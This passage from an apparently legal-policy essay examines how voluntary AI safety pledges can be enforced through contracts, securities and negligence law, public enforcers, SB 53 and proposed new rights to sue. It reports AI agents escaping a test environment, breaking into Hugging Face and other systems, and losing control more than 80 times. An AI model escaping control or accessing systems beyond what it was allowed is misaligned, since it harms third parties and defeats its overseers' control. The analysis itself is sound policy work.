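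Careful drafting can avoid most of the problem. The contract could entitle the bank to a 5% refund for every month in which the safeguard is missing. If the developer refuses to pay, the bank has lost money. If the contract allows it, the bank can also sue in a state court that still awards nominal damages for a breach that caused no harm.

A business customer, such as a bank, may be able to get more than money, because courts sometimes order a party to perform a contract when damages would be inadequate. But the developer could perhaps comply by adding the safeguard only to the bank's own access to the model. That would leave out other users, who are probably more likely than the bank's staff to try to build a biological weapon. A partner such as a cloud provider could ask for a promise that covers every user, but it might not be eager to enforce it, since it earns money when people use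 the model.

### Investors

Shareholders can sue a company that misled them about something important to its business. If a developer falsely tells the market that it runs a safeguard, investors may overpay for its shares. The Supreme Court held in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005) that paying an inflated price is not by itself a loss under federal securities law. An investor might resell at the same inflated price the next day, and she loses money only when the truth comes out and the shares fall.

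Suppose she buys a share for $100, a newspaper reports that the safeguard was missing, and the price drops to $92. She can claim up to $8 if she proves that the news about the safeguard caused the fall, that the developer made the false statement knowingly or recklessly, and that a reasonable investor would have cared. She can sue before the missing safeguard has harmed anyone. But she has no claim while the breach remains secret, which is when a lawsuit would be most useful to everyone else. She also has no loss to claim if the news doesn't lower the price.

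Vague pledges are a problem here too, because courts usually treat statements such as "we take safety seriously" as too general for an investor to rely on, while a statement that a particular test took place is specific enough to be false. Investors can use this route only against a company whose shares have a market price that reacts to news. Google's parent company and Meta have had one for years, but OpenAI was still preparing to go public in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

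A large company might face claims for billions of dollars, and the threat of such a lawsuit could encourage honesty about safeguards. But the threat would not necessarily make the models safer, because a developer can protect itself by disclosing that it has dropped a safeguard. Investors who expect the release to be profitable may welcome the decision.

### Pledges as evidence of negligence

Negligence law protects people who have never dealt with the developer, so it is the part of private law that best fits the public's interest in a safety pledge. A plaintiff must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her harm. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already matter to whether a developer took reasonable care. American courts look at what precautions were reasonable and do not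 simply accept industry practice. In a 1932 case about tugboats without working radio receivers, a court found a breach of the duty of care even though tugboats commonly went without them. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo the boats lost.

The same comparison works in the invented example, where a 1-in-10,000 chance of $100 billion in damage over the year is an expected loss of $10 million. If the safeguard would have cost $5 million, leaving it out looks careless. The developer's pledge would also help the plaintiff, because it shows that the developer knew about the danger and thought the precaution was practical.

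Still, Kierans and colleagues somewhat overstate the point when they write that voluntary standards have "legal force" through tort law. A jury can usually consider a company's own rules as evidence, but those rules do not settle what reasonable care requires. If they did, a developer that promised more than its rivals would face more liability than one that promised nothing.

The larger problem is that a negligence claim requires damage. American courts can also hold someone liable for undertaking to protect others, doing it carelessly, and increasing their danger. That seems close to a broken safety pledge, but this rule also applies only after somebody has suffered physical harm. Before then, a pledge can affect a developer only through fear of a future trial, which also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep the next pledge vague.

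### Suing too late

Someone who waits for better evidence of harm can miss the limitation period, after which the defendant can have the claim dismissed however strong it is. California generally allows four years to sue for breach of a written contract. The period usually starts at the breach, even if the customer has suffered no further loss, though courts may start it later when the plaintiff could not reasonably have discovered the breach. For negligence, the period does not normally start until there is damage.

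Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is a warning about this. Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, alleging that its leaders had broken their promise to keep it a nonprofit and had enriched themselves. This was not strictly a safety pledge, but it was a promise about how an AI developer would serve the public, and Musk had paid money towards it. He asked the court to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, undo OpenAI's restructuring and make the defendants pay its nonprofit arm more than $130 billion, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (Reuters, 2026) put the sum at $150 billion.

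After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury needed less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. Musk testified that he had believed Altman's reassurances and had concluded only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion, that OpenAI's leaders had "stolen" the charity. The jury found that he had known about the conduct as early as 2021. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day, 18 May 2026, and dismissed the claims (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

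Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Tom's Hardware reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because when Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact.

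A customer who learns that a safeguard is missing may be similarly tempted to wait, particularly if the developer assures her that it will restore the safeguard soon. The time limit for suing could also start to run when the press reports a breach, even for customers who never read the reports, if a court decides that they should have known. A customer with a contract should therefore probably sue before any harm occurs, although a bystander's negligence suit is premature at that point.

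### The people whom private law leaves out

The second view is right that a broken pledge can cause real losses before a catastrophe, and that courts can deal with some of them without making AI policy. If even a small claim survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiff can demand internal documents, and a record of skipped tests might interest regulators and voters far more than a refund would. A developer could avoid this disclosure by agreeing in a settlement to restore a safeguard that the judge would not have ordered.

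But the size of the claim depends on what the developer sold, which may have little to do with the danger. The unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had no subscribers who could say they had paid for monitoring. A developer that gives a dangerous model away also has no buyers, and one with few customers owes little in refunds even if it endangers the whole country.

In the invented example, the 290 million residents who do not subscribe have no purchase to sue over. Most own no shares in the developer, so they cannot sue as shareholders, and none can sue for negligence until they are hurt. They could argue that the developer made its contracts for their benefit, but courts generally require evidence that the contracting parties intended to give outsiders enforceable rights, and a commercial agreement can exclude such rights in one sentence.

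California's voters deliberately excluded most people in this position. The California Supreme Court explained in *Kwikset* that Proposition 64 was meant to stop "shakedown lawsuits" on behalf of people who had no dealings with the defendant. Public prosecutors can still sue under the same statutes without having lost money. An individual bystander has to rely entirely on that public enforcement, which the court thought was "of limited solace" to deceived buyers.

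## The case for leaving enforcement to public authorities

On the third view, bystanders should rely on public enforcers. A danger to everyone is a public matter, and governments already employ lawyers to handle such matters. If a state attorney general sues the developer in the hypothetical example, she acts for every resident of her state, whether or not they subscribe, and she does not have to find one whom the missing safeguard has harmed.

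### Why a public enforcer can act sooner

Tamlyn Hunt lost because of Article III, which does not constrain a state suing in its own courts under its own statutes. Those statutes usually let an attorney general act on the violation alone. A developer would also have trouble moving the case to federal court. It could not use the rule that lets citizens of different states litigate there, because a state is not a citizen of any state.

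An attorney general can also weigh the model's dangers against its benefits, as the first view wants elected officials to do. She can overlook a late report, focus on the omission most likely to kill people, and settle with a developer that restores the safeguard. When Alabama began investigating OpenAI in August 2026, the state Attorney General's Office spoke of protecting consumers while "striking the appropriate balance to foster innovation" (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In most states, voters who dislike the balance can replace the attorney general. One of the Supreme Court's concerns in *TransUnion* was that private plaintiffs are not accountable to the public in this way.

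Some supporters of public enforcement would also welcome private lawsuits. Others would keep private parties out, because they expect many plaintiffs to seek inconsistent orders and developers to respond by promising less. The drawback of exclusive public enforcement is that nobody else can sue if the one official with that power does nothing.

### What SB 53 punishes

California accepted that drawback in SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, called it the nation's first law regulating frontier developers. The law covers companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

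Such a developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk includes the risk of a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

A large developer that does not follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The penalty can apply even if nobody has died, lost money or read the framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for it.

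A company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. The invented developer, with $2.4 billion a year, would take in that much in under four hours. Suppose the safeguard it left out would have cost $5 million. If a court treats the whole year's omission as one violation, the developer saves $4 million even after paying the maximum penalty, so it comes out ahead even if the Attorney General is certain to catch it. If the court counts each month separately, the maximum becomes $12 million and the omission no longer saves money. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. Bad publicity would also harm the developer either way, but a penalty this small can do little by itself to deter a company that expects to earn billions from a release.

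Legislators had considered stronger measures. Earlier drafts of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for the worst violations, but the legislature removed both provisions before passing the bill. A previous bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model with $500 million in computing costs, the maximum penalties would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for later ones.

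SB 1047's large penalties would have applied only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. SB 53's penalties are much smaller, but they apply to a broken promise even when no harm is imminent.

SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that follows this process can therefore relax a promise before acting against it without violating the law. That may be the right rule for a law about honesty, but it does not guarantee any particular level of safety.

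### Older laws against deception

California's Unfair Competition Law is much easier for public prosecutors to use than for private plaintiffs, who can sue only if they have lost money or property. Prosecutors must show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but they do not have to produce anyone who believed it. A court can order the company to stop and impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation.

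Small penalties can add up because the number of violations can be enormous. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. If the invented developer left its pledge on its website after dropping the safeguard, and a judge counted one violation for each of its 10 million subscribers, a penalty of just $1 each would total $10 million, ten times the SB 53 maximum. Judges have considerable discretion over the count and the amount, and they must consider how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted and what the defendant can afford.

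The law also lets prosecutors enforce other statutes, because it bans any "unlawful" business practice. LawAI, a legal research group, expects California to use it to enforce AB 2013, a training-data disclosure law with no enforcement clause of its own.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive statements, meaning those likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, before anyone is injured. In 2002 it accused Microsoft of overstating the security of Passport, a service that stored people's passwords and personal details, although the FTC had found no break-in. Microsoft agreed to an order that required a proper security program and regular outside audits.

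Microsoft paid no fine, however, and an AI developer might not pay one for a first offense either. The Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the FTC cannot recover consumers' money through its main power to sue for injunctions. The agency can still seek refunds another way, but that process is slower and requires proof of dishonest or fraudulent conduct. It can generally seek civil penalties only when a company violates an existing order or a specific rule. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 because it had allegedly violated a 2012 order. An FTC order about a safety pledge would therefore be most useful if the developer broke the pledge again.

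### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53. Large developers must publish and follow safety frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had approved $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the amounts down before signing. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. This may matter more than the penalties, because an attorney general's staff who spend most of their time on fraud and housing cases would find it hard to judge whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge was adequate.

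Illinois SB 315 provides for the outside audits that California dropped. An auditor who checks a developer's records against its framework could find a skipped test that would otherwise stay secret, though how much this helps depends on who chooses the auditor and who reads the report.

The European Union's AI Act gives public authorities the most power. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, must assess and reduce that risk and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, the maximum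 fine would be $1.2 billion.

Under the act, the violation is the failure to control the risk, and a broken pledge is mainly evidence of that failure. A developer that ignored its own framework would have trouble showing that it had controlled the risk. The Commission can also accept a voluntary commitment that a developer offers during an inquiry and make it legally binding, which would prevent the developer from quietly editing it. The power to fine is only a few months old, so there is little record of its use to judge.

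### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early test of SB 53 came five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman described as the company's first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 February that the Midas Project had alleged that OpenAI did not apply the safeguards its framework required for such a model. Those safeguards address the model's own conduct, such as deceiving its developer or hiding its abilities.

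OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53, according to Fortune. *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog Intelligibberish, reports that OpenAI read the extra safeguards as applying only to a model that could also work autonomously over long periods, and that its tests had found GPT-5.3-Codex could not. The post adds that OpenAI conceded the wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

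OpenAI's reading may be right. The Attorney General would have to establish which OpenAI document was its framework under SB 53, since the company keeps a separate one for legal compliance, and prove that the text required the safeguards. But if ambiguity is a good defense, developers benefit from writing vague frameworks. A court could avoid this by asking how a reasonable reader would have understood the framework on the day of the release, and giving little weight to an interpretation the developer announced only afterward.

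No court has had occasion to decide whether OpenAI broke the law, and more than nine months later, the California Attorney General appears to have announced no action and published no opinion on the question. His office may have looked into the matter privately. It said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law. Still, other developers have learned nothing about what SB 53 requires, and a company wondering whether it could rely on ambiguous wording would have seen no reason not to.

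### From the Hugging Face intrusion to a lawsuit

Officials moved much faster after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July 2026, and on 4 August attorneys general from several states sent it a letter on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). They complained that OpenAI had run an agent (a model that acts on its own) without its usual cyber safeguards and had never confirmed that the testing environment was isolated. The agent escaped through a software vulnerability and reached the internet.

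In a letter, the attorneys general told OpenAI to stop the tests until it could show it could run them safely, and to protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. The letter was not a court order, so OpenAI had no legal duty to obey it. On 21 August, Alabama issued a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for documents, to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's law against deceptive trade practices.

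California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served his own subpoena at the end of September. He sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI announced the incident. That is quick for a lawsuit of this size, but a seven-day release, like Google's alleged one in February, would have ended long before he sued.

### What California alleges

The lawsuit, filed in state court in San Francisco, is the first by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. It names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and commercial arms, and makes two claims.

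The first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during training and testing, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI's assurances described its present practice, so the state does not have to prove that the company made a promise it intended to break. The claim also covers the agents' access to other organizations' systems. The agents reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged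 Safety Failures*.

The second claim is public nuisance. A private person in California can sue over a public nuisance only if it has injured her in some special way, but a public prosecutor can sue on behalf of the whole community. California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) mentions possible attacks on power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems and banks. OpenAI's agents are not known to have disabled any of these.

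The nuisance claim concerns the danger itself, while the deception claim concerns only what OpenAI said about it. But a judge who weighs the value of experiments against their risks makes much the same policy judgment that the first view would keep out of court, even though an elected official has asked her to. The precedents are mixed. A California appeals court held in *People v. ConAgra* (2017) that paint manufacturers had to pay to remove old lead paint from homes, which protected children who had not yet been poisoned. Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to extend public nuisance to the marketing of opioids. OpenAI's defense would be stronger if it had sold a product that someone else misused, but the state is suing over OpenAI's own experiments.

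California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to test its models safely. It also seeks the return of money that OpenAI obtained unlawfully, disgorgement of its profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Some reports say the state is seeking damages, but the complaint's title refers only to abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief.

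The penalties could be tiny or very large, depending on how the judge counts violations. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If she counted every person who read a false assurance, the maximum could be thousands of times larger. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models may well matter more than a penalty of either size.

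### Why the lawsuit does not rest on SB 53

California did not bring a separate claim under SB 53, though it seems the natural law to use against a developer that misdescribed its safety practices. The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. The state could still try to use an SB 53 violation as one of the "unlawful" practices in its first claim.

Press reports of the lawsuit give no reason why California sued under the Unfair Competition Law instead of SB 53, but several are likely. SB 53's enforcement section provides for a penalty, but California wants an order that changes OpenAI's testing. A claim under SB 53 would also have to identify a sentence in its framework that OpenAI had not followed, and OpenAI could answer that the sentence meant something else, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex. The Unfair Competition Law covers anything OpenAI told the public,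 wherever it appeared.

The duty to report incidents to the state is also narrow. One category covers loss of control of a model, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another covers models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. An intrusion that causes no physical injury may fall outside both. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI itself asked for the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

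OpenAI has publicly replied that the state seems to be singling it out for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. A spokesperson added that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a system for identifying agents that act against instructions, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These steps might persuade a judge that an order is unnecessary, but they do not show that the earlier assurances were true.

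No court has ruled on the claims. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, which covers a newsletter Bonta sent on 22 November, mentions no ruling.

### How Florida's case differs

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion. According to PPC Land (2026), the complaint has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Most of this resembles California's lawsuit, but Florida's case concerns people who used ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of releasing a product that encourages self-harm and violence while falsely assuring users that it was safe. It also alleges that ChatGPT causes addiction and cognitive harm and collects children's data without meaningful parental oversight.

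Florida can therefore point to people who were harmed. It may not need them for the deceptive practices claim, since Florida law lets the state sue when it decides that doing so serves the public interest. But they matter for negligence, and they probably influence which cases an official brings. Voters and judges can easily understand a lawsuit about an injured teenager. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October over harm to users, by Reuters' count, while only California had sued over the cyberattacks by mid-November.

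### Who decides which developer to sue

OpenAI complains that California singled it out, and public enforcement does work that way. NPR noted that Anthropic and Meta have also said their AI systems hacked into places where they should not have been. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but he has sued only OpenAI. He may have good reasons, since a prosecutor with limited staff should start with the worst case, and a judgment against OpenAI would warn the others. But the state wins no judgment against a developer it does not sue, and the public may never learn why it did not sue.

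California also has a financial interest in the companies it polices. The AI industry brought the state $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. In budget projections, that money helps turn the state's deficit into a surplus. This interest did not stop Bonta from suing, but it could still affect how much he demands in a settlement, particularly if OpenAI threatens to move.

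Officials sometimes bargain with a developer instead of suing it. In 2025 OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to block its restructuring. While reviewing the plan, they told the company that it and its industry were "not where they need to be" on safety, as The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety* (2025) reported. They later let the restructuring proceed on conditions, including that a safety committee have the power to halt a model's release. Officials who have a signed agreement with a developer are in a much better position than those who have only its public statements.

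But the people the agreement protects cannot enforce it. Members of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition have urged Bonta to revisit it and check whether OpenAI is keeping its commitments, according to the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group. They can do little more than hold press conferences and vote against him.

A change of government can also undo enforcement. In 2024 the FTC obtained an order restricting Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency set the order aside because it considered the original complaint legally inadequate and the order a burden on innovation. Supporters of the third view can reply that elected governments are entitled to change enforcement policy, but that is less reassuring to someone who needs a safety order to outlast one administration.

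### Staff and evidence

Eight lawyers besides Bonta appear on California's complaint. They face a company that can hire far more, and the state has many other laws to enforce. New York's new office should help with expertise, and states can share the work, as they did in the August letter. A state can also hire outside law firms for a share of the proceeds, though a firm paid this way has little reason to take a case where the only realistic result is an order to restore a safeguard.

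Public enforcers have a clear advantage in getting evidence because they can issue subpoenas before they sue, whereas a private plaintiff usually has to survive a motion to dismiss before she sees any internal documents. NPR reported that the figure of more than 80 losses of control is higher than anything OpenAI had published or outside researchers had found.

Subpoena power has limits, at least when a company resists. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that California alleges OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", together with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to. The state could ask a judge to enforce the subpoenas, and now that it has sued, it can also demand documents in the lawsuit. Each step takes time, and the developer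 can train another model in the meantime.

### Federal preemption

Most of the authorities with these powers are states, and Congress can override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself, so the task force has to persuade a judge that existing federal law or the Constitution does.

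Developers can bring such challenges too. LawAI reported that xAI has argued that California's law on training data takes its trade secrets without compensation. A developer might make a similar argument against a duty to publish its safety plans, although SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets.

*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a comprehensive federal bill, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, was still before Congress in November 2026. Replacing fifty sets of state rules with one could suit the third view if Congress gave a federal agency the power to enforce safety frameworks and the staff to use it. If Congress displaced the state laws without doing so, the public would have to rely on promises such as the agreement that the White House organized with major AI companies, which NPR described as nonbinding.

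General laws would probably be safer from preemption than SB 53. Proposals to block state AI regulation have tended to exempt laws that treat AI companies like other businesses, and a ban on deceiving customers applies to every business. This may be another reason California relied on the Unfair Competition Law, although its lawyers have not said so.

### Whether anyone acts before an incident

No public authority appears to have sued or fined a frontier developer over a broken safety pledge that no incident had exposed. The accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex came closest to the invented example, with a specific promise, an alleged breach and no known victim, but it led to no action by a public authority. The investigations of OpenAI's testing began after an attack on another company. The warning from California and Delaware in 2025 came days after the parents of a dead teenager sued OpenAI.

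California's lawsuit reaches beyond the original incident. Most of the 80 losses of control were unknown to the public, and the state wants an order against future dangers that may be far worse than the attack on Hugging Face. But the state discovered the extent of the problem because one victim noticed the intrusion and reported it. If a safeguard against biological weapons were missing, the state might not find out until somebody had used the model to make such a weapon.

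Public enforcers can act before anyone is harmed. The FTC did so with Microsoft in 2002, after privacy groups complained. In 2024 the Texas Attorney General settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI software to hospitals and had advertised a rate of serious errors below 1 in 100,000. The Attorney General concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate but did not allege that any patient had been hurt. The settlement required the company to explain its claims properly but imposed no fine. Both companies had made specific claims about products they were already selling. Such claims are easier to investigate than a promise about how a company will treat a model that nobody outside it has seen.

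SB 53 should make some breaches easier to find. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. But developers write those summaries themselves and can't report problems they haven't noticed. OpenAI, for example, had an escape that it failed to notice before the attack on Hugging Face.

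## The case for new private rights to sue before harm

The Midas Project could not take its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex to court, because only California's Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties. Supporters of the fourth view think that when officials are slow or unwilling to act, legislatures should let others enforce a safety pledge before anyone is hurt.

People suing under a new private right would not need to have bought anything, unlike the customers and investors who can already sue under private law. A legislature can create that right in a single sentence. But Congress cannot waive the injury requirement in federal court, so much depends on how the legislature designs the right.

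### Citizen suits

Many American pollution statutes let members of the public sue to enforce regulatory duties, in what is called a citizen suit. Under the Clean Water Act, a citizen can sue a factory that discharges more than its permit allows. The judge can order the factory to comply and impose civil penalties, but the penalties go to the US Treasury, and a citizen who wins recovers only her legal costs. She must give the factory and the government 60 days' notice before suing, and she cannot sue if the government is already diligently prosecuting the factory.

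*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) is the leading case. Laidlaw ran a hazardous waste incinerator in South Carolina and exceeded its limit on mercury discharges into a nearby river 489 times. When Friends of the Earth gave notice that it planned to sue, Laidlaw asked the state to sue first. Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and the two sides settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. The trial judge decided this was not diligent prosecution and let the citizen suit continue. He imposed a penalty of $405,800, although he found no proof that the mercury had harmed the river.

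The Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs had standing anyway. Standing depended on injury to them, and people who lived nearby had stopped swimming and fishing because they reasonably worried about the discharges. Laidlaw also argued that a penalty paid to the Treasury could not help a local swimmer. The Court disagreed, because a company that has to pay is less likely to pollute the river again.

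That reasoning would help someone who sued an AI developer for a penalty payable to the state, if the violation was still going on when she sued. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), the Court held that a group lacked standing because the company it sued had filed its overdue reports before the lawsuit began. A developer that restored a missing safeguard during the notice period could probably defeat a suit in the same way. The public would then have its safeguard back, so whether this is a defect depends on the statute's purpose.

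The injury is harder to establish. Laidlaw's neighbors could say what they had stopped doing at a particular river. The resident in the invented example has probably not changed her behavior because of a 1-in-30-million risk, and if she had, *Clapper* suggests that a court would call the change self-inflicted. Nothing from the model has reached her, whereas Laidlaw's mercury was in the river. A better plaintiff might be a hospital or software company that is a plausible target for AI agents and has had to disconnect some of its systems because a developer failed to contain its agents.

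### A right to make officials act

Congress can also give people a procedural right to have an agency follow the law when it makes a decision. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), Massachusetts challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The state was losing coastal land it owned to the rising sea. American cars and trucks produced only about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and the agency argued that regulating them would not save the coast while emissions from China and India were growing.

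The Court ruled for Massachusetts by five votes to four. It held that a plaintiff with a procedural right does not have to meet all the usual standards for immediacy and redressability, and that slowing the damage would help even if other countries kept polluting. It also gave weight to Massachusetts being a state.

*Massachusetts* did not help Tamlyn Hunt, because Congress had authorized the challenge in that case and no statute gave him a comparable right. He was also a private citizen suing a company, and he had no physical loss comparable to the state's eroding coastline.

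A new statute could create the missing right. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Congress could let people sue if the Under Secretary missed that deadline or ignored a developer's failure to comply. They would still need an interest of their own, because the Supreme Court held in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009) that losing a procedural right is not by itself an injury. If they won, the court would only order the Under Secretary to act, and the Under Secretary might then take a year to decide that the developer had done nothing wrong.

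### Fixed sums for each violation

Some statutes let a plaintiff recover a set sum without proving how much she lost. A person who gets an illegal robocall, for example, can claim up to $1,500. With similar statutory damages for broken safety pledges, a subscriber would not have to prove what a missing safeguard was worth to her. But after *TransUnion*, she would still have to show a federal court that she suffered some concrete harm. A subscriber who paid for the safeguard may be able to do that, but a bystander who paid nothing gains little from the set sum.

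The amount a statute awards each plaintiff can matter more than any of its other terms. At $5,000 for each of the hypothetical developer's 10 million subscribers, a single class action would be worth $50 billion, more than twenty years of the developer's income. An award of $1 per subscriber would match the $10 million expected loss from the missing safeguard.

### Suing for the government and keeping a share

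A plaintiff with no injury of her own can sometimes sue over the government's injury. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), a former lawyer for Vermont's environmental agency accused the agency of overstating the hours its staff had worked on federally funded projects. The Supreme Court held that the federal government had in effect assigned him part of its claim, so the government's injury gave him standing. He lost because the act did not allow private suits against a state.

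The False Claims Act already covers some broken pledges. Cisco paid $8.6 million in 2019 to settle claims that it had sold federal and state agencies video surveillance software with known security flaws. The whistleblower received about a fifth of the money, although nobody had shown that a hacker had used the flaws. If a developer sells a model to a federal agency while falsely certifying that a safeguard is running, an employee who knows the certification is false could bring a similar case.

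It is less clear whether Congress could use the same method for people who are not customers. The Court wrote in *Stevens* that the fraud had injured the government in two ways, by taking its money and by violating its laws. A developer that breaks its framework may have taken no government money. The Court did not need to decide whether breaking the law is enough by itself. If it is, Congress could let anyone sue over a safety framework for a share of the penalty.

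The Court left open a separate constitutional problem. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that these suits are unconstitutional because they give executive power to people the president did not appoint. That decision was appealed.

California's Private Attorneys General Act is a state version for employment law. It lets workers sue their employer for civil penalties on the state's behalf, with 65% going to the state and 35% to the workers. The Ninth Circuit held in *Magadia v. Wal-Mart* (2021) that the Act differs too much from the False Claims Act to give workers federal standing over violations that did not affect them. State courts can still hear such cases.

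An even closer model is Proposition 65, which California voters passed in 1986. It requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. Anyone can sue in the public interest without having been exposed to the chemical, and a successful plaintiff keeps a quarter of the penalty. She must first give 60 days' notice and, in a warning case, certify that she has consulted an expert. A legislature could replace the chemical warning with a safety framework and leave most of the rest unchanged. But the results might not be encouraging. Businesses have learned that an unnecessary warning is safer than a missing one, so Californians see cancer warnings in parking garages and coffee shops and tend to ignore them.

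### Rights that work only in state court

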